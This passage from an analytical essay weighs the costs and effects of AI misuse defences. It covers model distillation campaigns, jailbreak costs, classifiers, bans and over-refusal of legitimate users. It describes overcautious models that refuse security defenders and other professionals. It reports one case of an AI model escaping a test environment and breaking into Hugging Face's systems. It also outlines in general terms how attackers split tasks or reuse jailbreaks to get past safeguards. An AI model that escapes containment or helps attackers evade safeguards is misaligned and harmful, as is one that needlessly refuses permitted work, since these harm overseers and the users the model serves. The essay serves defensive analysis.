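Anthropic published its first account of such campaigns in February 2026, and more followed, as Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes in September. The two accounts attribute these numbers of exchanges with Claude to five Chinese companies:

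| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

Part of the increase may reflect better detection. DeepSeek and Moonshot also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, so not every exchange began as an attempt to copy it. Still, there is no sign in the figures that bans and publicity deterred these companies. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the injured party, though American government agencies have made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu.

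Alibaba's campaign shows how little a ban can cost an attacker on this scale. The campaign used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Even at $50 each, the higher of the two account prices in the earlier example, replacing 5,000 accounts would cost $250,000. Spread over 151 million exchanges, that is about a sixth of a cent per exchange.

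The campaign also seems to have grown. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about it in June and counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If both counts cover the same kind of traffic, more than 120 million exchanges took place between 5 June and the end of July, or over two million a day.

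Attackers may pay less than honest customers. Uren describes a grey market where people in China buy access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. The sellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several people, and sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that want training data. Some pass off a cheaper model as an expensive one. When an identity check can't be faked, agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass it. University staff, students, programmers and hobbyists help pay for this infrastructure, so a distiller bears only part of the cost. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need to run accounts to get that material.

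Uren concludes that restrictions short of an outright ban will have limited effect, because the market will adjust. That seems right for ordinary access to a widely sold model, but less clearly so for the capabilities that developers guard most closely. Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's skill at cybersecurity tasks, but Fable's safeguards degraded the attack and the company eventually gave up. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because, Anthropic says, they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. In this case, making extraction harder led a well-resourced attacker to switch to other models.

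Developers can also reduce V, the value of what the attacker gets. In a 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their models' replies when they suspect distillation, so that the copied material is worth less. This has an advantage over blocking, because the agencies found that distillers automatically switch to another access route when a developer blocks one. However, distillers test the quality of the replies to detect such countermeasures, so developers have to make the damage hard to notice.

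Anthropic now gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. In response, attackers looked for ways to recover the full reasoning. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Such a search is a small expense for a company that plans to reuse the successful techniques on a large scale.

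### States and criminals

Bans did no better against a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to several AI models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found that the platform served dozens of life scientists, some with military links. It banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities, while its users continued to reach Claude through other companies' services.

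The classifier had more effect than the bans. It blocked all the exchanges associated with the original requests, and the operator changed its service to send biology questions to more permissive models. The platform's users could still use AI, but they lost Claude's help with the work the classifier covered. Claude still edited some of the researchers' later papers.

In another case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude for work on a dangerous strain of bird flu. The researcher sent thousands of messages, all to two of Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Even a partly successful defence can therefore reduce what a determined attacker gains, if the models they can still use are much weaker.

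Both cases show institutions with laboratories and money making some effort to use models that their countries can't buy openly. Neither proves that the institution intended to build a weapon, since the same research can also be used to develop vaccines or treatments. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

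Criminals often avoid the price by using stolen access. One activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The customer received the bill and appeared to be responsible for the activity. A Russian-speaking criminal group used similar stolen access to attack about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. Restricting access worked better here than charging more would have, because the group was not paying for the access it used.

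Cisco's Talos group, which investigates cyberattacks, studied prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The histories came from machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. The hackers divided their work into pieces that looked harmless, and Talos saw no sophisticated evasion methods. The pattern was the same across models and platforms.

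This study provides little evidence on whether having to make a lot of effort deters hackers, because these hackers needed hardly any. It shows that the strongest results from safeguard tests don't describe everyday misuse. Testers usually measure how hard it is to get forbidden answers about weapons, whereas most of a hacker's requests resemble those of a programmer or a security team. The sample probably leans towards careless people, since careful ones don't leave their logs where researchers can find them. If even careless hackers got past the guardrails without special effort, careful ones presumably did too.

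These cases show that some attackers persist, but they can't show what share of attackers are deterred. Developers can report only the campaigns they notice, so the most skilful attackers may be missing. People who gave up after a refusal are also missing, because nobody writes case studies about them.

### The cheapest adequate model

FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. The outcome then depends on whether the attacker first gives up, attracts attention, or finds a model weak enough to break. Everyone's safety therefore depends heavily on the weakest capable model within reach. FAR.AI's cost estimates for the four models it tested range from $58 to more than $14,000, so an attacker who is happy with any of them has no reason to pay the higher price.

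Some attackers care which model they use. Suppose the strongest model's help is worth $100,000 to an attacker and a weaker model's help is worth $60,000. The attacker has reason to keep trying to break the stronger model until doing so costs $40,000 more than breaking the weaker one. Past that point, the attacker switches and gets help worth $40,000 less, however much further the developer raises the stronger model's price. The benefit of raising the price is therefore limited by how much better the defended model is than the best cheap alternative.

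Some alternatives are very cheap. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, through its maker's official API. The model refused every harmful request when asked directly, but three kinds of attack succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, including biological and chemical weapons, with almost no loss of competence. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort, which would cost between $38 and $375 at the illustrative rate of $150 an hour.

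The 15-minute attack was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. In the cost formula, k (the number of uses before a jailbreak stops working) has no limit for copies already downloaded, so the search cost per use falls towards zero.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) compared open and closed models in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. Their company, Scale AI, sent 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse to six models in September 2026. A language model judged whether each reply was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, which was open-weight, gave such replies to 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model did so for less than 16%, and the best two for less than 1%. If every prompt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need two or three attempts on average with the open model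 and more than 100 with either of the best two closed models.

Oathout and colleagues expect attackers who meet a refusal to switch to a more permissive model. Cisco Talos's *The story behind the intelligence* describes adversaries as already using unconstrained models freely. But Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Talos's own study of prompt logs found hackers of all skill levels working mostly with closed models.

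These findings are compatible if attackers switch models only when they have to. A closed model that writes better code is worth a little inconvenience, and the guardrails in the Talos study caused very little. Zhipu and the covert biology platform switched after stronger safeguards had made Claude much less useful to them. Substitution therefore limits how much defenders can deter attackers by making each attempt harder, but it doesn't justify leaving attempts easy. If every closed model were as easy to break as the easiest open one, attackers would get the best help available with almost no effort.

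A higher price deters attackers less over time, because open models catch up with closed ones. In late 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. An attacker who can wait that long can run a model with today's best abilities on a private computer, where no developer can ban, delay or monitor them.

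### Attacks get cheaper

An attack also gets cheaper over time, even if the defence stays the same. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price of tokens at a given level of performance falls 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another study that found a yearly fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another.

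Suppose an attack costs $13,000 today, all of it for computation by AI models. If the price of that computation falls 13-fold each year, the same attack would cost $1,000 in a year and $77 in two. If half of the $13,000 instead pays for accounts that have passed an identity check, and the price of those accounts doesn't change, the attack would cost $7,000 after a year and a little over $6,500 after two. Requiring verified accounts should therefore stay effective longer than puzzles or query fees, whose burden shrinks as computing gets cheaper.

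Even that charge may not last, because the criminal group that attacked the thirty AI companies had automated the creation of verified accounts on other services, including the identity checks. Computing costs also fall at different speeds. An attacker pays the current price of the target model, and the newest models are usually the most expensive, so the 13-fold figure applies better to the attacker's own tools, such as the model that writes and improves the attempts.

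Automated tools increasingly replace skilled labour, which is often an attacker's largest expense. Suppose these tools cut the delay from the safeguards in the invented project from 30 days to three. The share of impatient attackers who finish then rises from 37% to 58%, close to the 61% who would finish with no safeguards.

Real operations also suggest that AI is lowering attackers' costs. Oathout and colleagues note that AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work in a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. By 2026, Anthropic had described one French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and breached at least 14 of them, and an espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations and included two undergraduates. Anthropic concludes that AI has largely removed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. As attackers' costs fall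 and the possible gains stay about the same, targets that were once not worth the trouble become worth attacking.

AI can also spare attackers the extra work that defenders impose on them. A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Detection used to mean weeks of new work for such a group. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, evade new detections faster than defenders can introduce them.

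Defenders can also make attacks more expensive, sometimes faster than computing gets cheaper. AISI's 40-fold rise in expert effort comes from a single comparison, but it shows that falling computing costs don't by themselves defeat this defence, provided the developer keeps improving its safeguards. Without those improvements, the price of an attack will soon be too low to deter attackers.

### What defenders can do with the time

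Delaying an attacker who will eventually succeed is still worthwhile if somebody uses the time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for this time in the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The buffer lasts from when a dangerous capability first appears until it is widely available.

Suppose a closed model gains a new ability to find software flaws in January, and an open-weight model matches it in September. If the closed model's safeguards hold until then, defenders have eight months to find and repair the flaws. If somebody publishes a cheap universal jailbreak in February, defenders have only one month. The safeguards can keep this period from ending early, but they can't extend it beyond September, because attackers no longer need the closed model after that.

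Preparation helps more against patient attackers than raising the price of each attempt does. In the uplift model, Clymer and colleagues treat measures such as strengthening critical infrastructure as reducing either D, the damage from each success, or the chance of success. Halving D halves the risk from every attacker, whereas a further 30 days of delay in the invented project cut the risk from the patient group by only 5%.

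Eight months would help more against some threats than others. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, and AI can help find them, but customers may take much longer to install the fixes. Developing and stockpiling a new vaccine would normally take years. The extra time also helps only if defenders use it to prepare for the attack.

Delay also gives the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes all safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, because each novice still had weeks or months of work to do. A developer that needs one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access would therefore act in time. A large organisation that had already finished its preparations could move much faster, and Clymer and colleagues leave threats that develop within days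 as an unsolved problem.

### More attempts leave more traces

An attacker who has to make more attempts, open more accounts or use more intermediaries also leaves more evidence, which makes the operation more likely to be discovered. Suppose each flagged attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading an investigator to the whole operation. The chance of discovery is then 9.5% after 100 flags and 95% after 3,000.

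The distillers' prompts looked harmless individually, but their volume made them detectable, since variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced some of them to individual researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. In the biology case, a single blocked request led investigators to a platform with dozens of users.

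The traffic from repeated attempts doesn't help defenders much in detecting an attacker who can hide it among other people's, by using a reseller's pooled accounts or a stolen key. A patient attacker can also spread the attempts over months, although that gives defenders more time to prepare.

Discovery deters an attacker only if it has unpleasant consequences. An individual criminal may face arrest. A company may have assets abroad, and Anthropic pointed out in its letter to lawmakers that Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States. Uren thinks direct action against particular companies is more promising than trying to dismantle the grey market, but doubts that the American government will risk its relations with China by taking such action. In June 2026, the government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on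 a trade blacklist. When a state's own intelligence service is discovered, it usually has to do little more than replace the accounts it lost.

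## What do these defences cost legitimate users?

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 100 are attackers, and its detector catches 90% of the attackers but wrongly flags one honest user in 1,000. It flags 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users is an attacker.

In general, let π be the share of users who are attackers, s the share of attackers the detector catches, and f the share of honest users it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is then

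πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When attackers are this rare, raising s hardly helps. A detector that caught all 100 attackers would still flag 100 innocent users for each attacker. The developer would have to cut f from one in 1,000 to about nine in a million for half of the flagged users to be attackers.

### A ban or a second check

The detector in the example flags about 111 innocent people for every attacker it catches. If the service asks everyone flagged to complete a five-minute check, those 111 people lose about nine hours in total. If the service closes their accounts instead, they lose their saved work and perhaps a tool they need for their jobs. A check can be fair even when the suspicion is weak, because its purpose is to find out whether the suspicion is right. If the service bans everyone flagged, it acts as if the suspicion were proven, when in this example it would be wrong 99 times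 in 100.

If each user pays $20 a month, closing 10,000 innocent accounts costs the developer $2.4 million a year, or about $27,000 for each attacker removed. The attackers can return by paying for a new account, and many of the honest customers will go to a competitor.

Blocking a single answer falls between the two. If one successful attack could kill many people, a developer can reasonably refuse a request even when there is only a 1% chance that it comes from an attacker. An honest user who is refused loses that answer but keeps their account.

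### What classifiers refuse and what they cost to run

Some of the best measurements come from tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. According to Sharma and colleagues, the prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, and cut the success rate of a large set of jailbreak attempts from 86% to below 5%.

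The refusal rate also depends on how many subjects a classifier covers. A version that used the same methods but also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks the user's message and the model's reply together instead of separately, as the older system did. This helps it interpret ambiguous replies. The change alone roughly halved refusals but increased computation by 50%.

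To reduce the compute needed for screening, the team split it into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself deny the user an answer. If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of the traffic, the two together use 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second on everything.

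The final version uses an even cheaper first stage, a probe, which is a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces while it writes. The team ran this version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it found suspicious, about one request in 18 would have failed. The four systems compare as follows:

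| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Message and reply read together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, measured from the 0.38% rate in the original 2025 test. Compared with the previous generation in the table, refusals fell by only about a third. Most of the savings in computation came from the two stages and the probe, while the reduction in refusals came mainly from reading both sides of the exchange. The final version refuses slightly more harmless requests than the two before it but uses much less computation.

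Each of these rates presumably includes some refusals of real attacks as well as mistaken refusals. The rates also cover only weapons classifiers on one company's service. Claude Fable 5's stricter classifiers probably refuse requests at higher rates.

### Defences that damage the model

Other defences can cost users much more. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 published defences on six small open-weight models. They measured how many harmful requests each model still answered, how many ordinary requests it refused outright, and how well it did on standard tests. These are some of the results for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters:

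| Defence | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | School mathematics | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 42% |
| Perplexity filter (blocks improbable text) | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% |
| Llama Guard (checks the reply) | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 14% |
| SmoothLLM (compares answers to altered copies of the prompt) | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 41% |
| Intention Analysis (model first works out what the user wants) | 14.0% | 2.8% | 1% | 24% |
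| Self-Defend (model first judges whether the request is harmful) | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% |

Self-Defend stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the model then refused two thirds of ordinary requests and could no longer do school mathematics. Llama Guard had little effect on legitimate use except on health questions, where accuracy fell by two thirds. SmoothLLM makes the model answer several times, and it increased waiting time and energy use by more than 400% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

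Zhang and colleagues found that the perplexity filter refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on all six models they tested. This undermines their suggestion that simple rules such as this filter are often the safest default for general assistants because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. The filter may have blocked real messages more than test questions because real messages are full of fragments and typing errors, while test questions are cleanly written.

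The study probably understates the benefits of some defences, because its harmful requests were plain questions instead of jailbreaks. Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, for example, were designed to stop attacks that add strange strings of characters. The models tested are also much weaker than current products. Still, a developer who measured only blocked attacks would have chosen Self-Defend without noticing its effect on legitimate users.

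### How people react to refusals

An uninformative refusal makes each false positive worse because the legitimate user can't tell whether the request broke a rule, the wording set off a filter or the service failed.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate eight exchanges each while imagining either an innocent or a malicious purpose. The exchanges contained five kinds of reply: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that pointed to general resources, and partial help, which gave general information without details anyone could act on. People rated the full answer highest. Partial help lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did, and the other two kinds fell in between. The imagined purpose made almost no difference.

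The partial answers were the most popular option, but they were deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything was missing. This is a milder form of the deception in decoy answers. Declining openly and pointing to general resources is the nearest honest equivalent, but it was less popular. Partial help may also be useful to an attacker who splits a task into pieces and collects the answers.

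Giving a reason for a refusal helps most when refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions and answers each. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four, with or without a reason. Among people who saw two refusals, a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, it raised satisfaction only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants preferred wrong answers to refusals, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate.

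The refusals in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, and even the rarer ones made up 11% of replies. If the pattern holds for safety refusals, a short explanation will satisfy an ordinary user who is refused once or twice a year but do little for a specialist who is refused several times a day.

### Can honest users rephrase?

Some of these defences can hinder legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to three 2024 models during a competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. When students stated that they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% otherwise. When the researchers removed these statements but kept the tasks the same, refusals fell from 21.8%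 to 13.7%, which suggests that the higher rate wasn't only due to these students asking for more sensitive things.

The models may have learned to discount such statements because attackers make them too. A model is right to give little weight to a claim it can't check, but here people did worse by telling the truth. An uninformative refusal doesn't show them that they should explain less, so they would have to discover this by trial and error.

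Others try again. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) examines logs of people who used chat models to write stories. After a model refused a sensitive request, 17% of the next prompts repeated the same text within two hours. For the average user, about 36% of these repeats got past the refusal. Among people who tried both, a repeat worked 28% of the time in a new conversation and 7% in the old one. Some people give up instead. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), one student insulted the model and left after it declined a task because it couldn't see some pictures.

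Honest users who retry refused requests are hard for monitoring to distinguish from attackers. A novelist, for example, might send the same refused scene in three separate conversations. If the service logs near-copies of refused requests, each retry adds to the novelist's record.

Explaining a refusal can help attackers learn, but how much depends on the explanation. If a refusal names one of eight equally likely categories, such as chemical weapons, it reveals at most three bits of information, and an attacker who asked about nerve agents already knew the category. Naming the same category again adds nothing. A message that identified the offending phrase or showed a score would give the attacker something new each time. Honest users mainly need to know that a safety rule caused the refusal and where to turn if it was a mistake. Naming the category and a route to help therefore seems a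 better compromise than saying nothing, particularly since AISI's automated attack didn't need reasons.

### The people who meet the most refusals

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a few people. Suppose a service refuses 0.05% of requests, and half of the refusals fall on specialists who send 1% of the requests. Specialists then have 2.5% of their requests refused. A specialist who sends ten requests a day would get 20 refusals in 80 days, while any other user sending as many would take almost 22 years. If the service counts every refusal as a flag and closes accounts after 20 flags, it would close a specialist's account four or five times a year.

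Security staff are the clearest example because they have to discuss attacks to stop them. Every request in the student competition was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Campbell and colleagues counted vague or evasive answers as refusals, so the share of flat refusals was lower. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening systems against attack and 34.3% about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and an open-weight Llama model 6.6%.

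David Bianco of Cisco's Talos group calls this burden the "safety penalty". In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bianco's essay *The safety penalty* (2026), the model Hugging Face normally used refused to help investigate the break-in. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Most organisations lack the expertise to switch models during an emergency.

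Bianco goes too far in arguing that attackers escape this penalty entirely because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, since Talos's own study of prompt logs found hackers working mostly with closed models. But those hackers could split their work into harmless-looking pieces at their own pace, while a defender during a break-in has less time and often has to show the model the malicious code itself.

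There is less evidence about biologists and chemists, but it supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason to use it for screening and not for the final decision.

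### People without the right papers

Identity checks are hardest on legitimate users who can't produce an accepted document, such as refugees, people with expired papers, and people who have only a digital document when the service requires a physical one. They could get in only by cheating, for example by paying someone else to pass the check, as an attacker can.

Suppose 2% of the 10 million users in the example have no document that the check accepts. If everyone must pass the check, the service shuts out 200,000 people, 20 times as many as the detector wrongly flags. If only flagged users must pass it, the service shuts out about 200.

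Even people who have identity documents can be banned, as complaints from Claude users with Russian passports suggest. A developer may have legal or commercial reasons not to serve a country, but a ban for those reasons is not evidence that the person misused the model.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Letting banned users appeal can correct individual mistakes, but it leaves much of the damage in place. Suppose the service bans everyone the detector flags, and a fifth of the 10,000 innocent people and half of the 90 attackers appeal. Reviewers then have 2,000 honest appeals and 45 dishonest ones. If they decide 90% of each group correctly, they restore 1,800 innocent people and four or five attackers. Most appeals succeed, but 8,200 innocent people remain banned, 8,000 of them because they never appealed.

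The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many bans were wrong. A low share may mean that the bans were accurate, but it may also mean that reviewers hardly looked, or that honest users gave up while attackers kept appealing. Independent reviewers would get a better estimate by examining a random sample of all bans, appealed or not. Complaints in the press can't replace such a sample because they don't show how many bans were mistaken or how many of the people complaining had broken the rules.

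Bans are harder to appeal when the developer keeps the reasons secret. A user told only of "suspicious activity" wouldn't know to explain that their questions were for a toxicology course. But a list of the flagged messages would show an attacker what the monitor had detected. The developer could instead name the general subject and the period, and let a reviewer see the messages themselves. The reviewer needs to be a person, or at least a different system, since the classifier that made the mistake would probably repeat it.

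### Years of stored suspicion

Long-term monitoring reduces users' privacy even when nobody loses an account. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts, affairs and crimes committed against them. A file of each user's most suspicious requests leaves out the harmless context that would explain them, so a crime novelist may look like a murderer. An employee could misuse the file, a thief could publish it and a court could demand it. Identity checks make these risks worse because they link the file to a legal name.

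If investigators in the example read the conversations of everyone flagged, they would read those of 10,000 innocent people to find 90 attackers. Other users may censor themselves. For example, a nurse may stop asking about overdoses if she fears the questions will count against her, and refusal rates would not measure that loss.

A developer can reduce the intrusion by storing less. A running total of suspicion needs only one number per user, and the developer can lower it over time. But a number doesn't reveal the goal of a task split across several requests, and a patient attacker can wait for a short-lived record to disappear. Deleting the text also harms people who appeal, since it may be the only proof that their questions were innocent. One compromise is to delete unflagged text quickly and keep flagged text until the appeal deadline has passed.

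### When the filters are not good enough

A developer with a weak classifier can set it to block more, but this also blocks more requests from honest users. The developer can also withhold the model, as Anthropic did when it paused widespread release in November 2026. The pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to Crossmap News' *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026).

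A pause affects every customer, including the great majority whose requests would never have been refused. They can still use the existing models, so they lose only what the new ones would have added. That may be very little for someone who wants help with e-mail, but it could be a lot for a medical researcher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the pause, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. The burden on honest users depends on these too. A classifier that separates attackers from toxicologists more accurately would let the company release the model without refusing more of the toxicologists' questions.

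### Vetted access for professionals

The obvious remedy for specialists is to verify who they are and then relax the safeguards for their field. The proof has to come from the user's account, because anyone can claim in a prompt to be a security researcher. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should be able to consider authorisation, since in real security work it is explicit, auditable and tied to a person's role.

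Vetting works best for staff of large, well-known institutions. Students, independent researchers and small firms in poor countries find it harder to prove their role, although many of them do the same work. Vetting also has to happen in advance, so a company that applies for access on the day of a break-in will probably get it too late.

A vetted account is also worth stealing. If finding a jailbreak for the best-defended models costs more than $14,000, as FAR.AI estimates for one method, an attacker might pay a similar amount for a stolen account that doesn't need one. Developers can limit the damage by continuing to monitor vetted accounts and by relaxing the rules only for the subject a person works on. A hospital toxicologist, for example, would get detailed answers about poisons but not about breaking into networks.

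Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse requests and keep a fallback model that won't refuse. The fallback protects them from one provider's decisions, but it requires staff who can run an open-weight model, and such models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

A developer can also help professionals it hasn't vetted by changing what it refuses. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) criticises bans on broad topics and proposes judging each request by its technical content. It weighs the request's contribution to an attack, its risk and its complexity against its benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. If 10,000 defenders ask a question for every attacker who does, refusing it mostly hurts defenders. But attackers can split a harmful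 task into common questions, so this approach still needs monitoring across requests.

### Graduated responses

A developer can also increase the burden on a user in steps, as evidence of an attack grows. Suppose the 10,090 flagged users in the example go through a second check that catches 90% of the attackers among them and wrongly fails 1% of the innocent. This leaves 81 attackers and 100 innocent people. At half an hour each, staff can review these 181 accounts in about 90 hours, whereas reviewing everyone flagged would take over 5,000. If the reviewers are right 95% of the time, the service bans 77 attackers and five innocent people. Banning everyone flagged immediately would have caught 13 more attackers and 9,995 more innocent people.

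The real figures would be less favourable, because the two checks would tend to make the same mistakes. If the first classifier flags a harmless question about toxins, the second often will too. If the second check wrongly failed 20% of the innocent people instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain for review, and the reviewers would need more than 1,000 hours. A second check helps most when it uses evidence other than the question's wording, such as the age of the account or a confirmed employer.

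A visible step, such as a sudden request for a passport, also warns the attacker. If an investigation matters more than stopping the next attempt, the developer may have to rely on steps the attacker can't see.

The same arithmetic applies to adding friction only for suspicious traffic. A five-minute check would take 833,000 hours if all 10 million users had to complete it, but about 840 hours if only flagged users did. Targeting also helps with puzzles, because it is hard to make them burdensome for attackers yet tolerable for everyone else. The drawback is that the ten attackers the detector missed face no added friction.

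Specialists would still face checks more often than other users, because their work keeps looking suspicious. After a specialist passes a check, the service can exempt their account for some months, but anyone who steals the account during that time would also avoid the checks.
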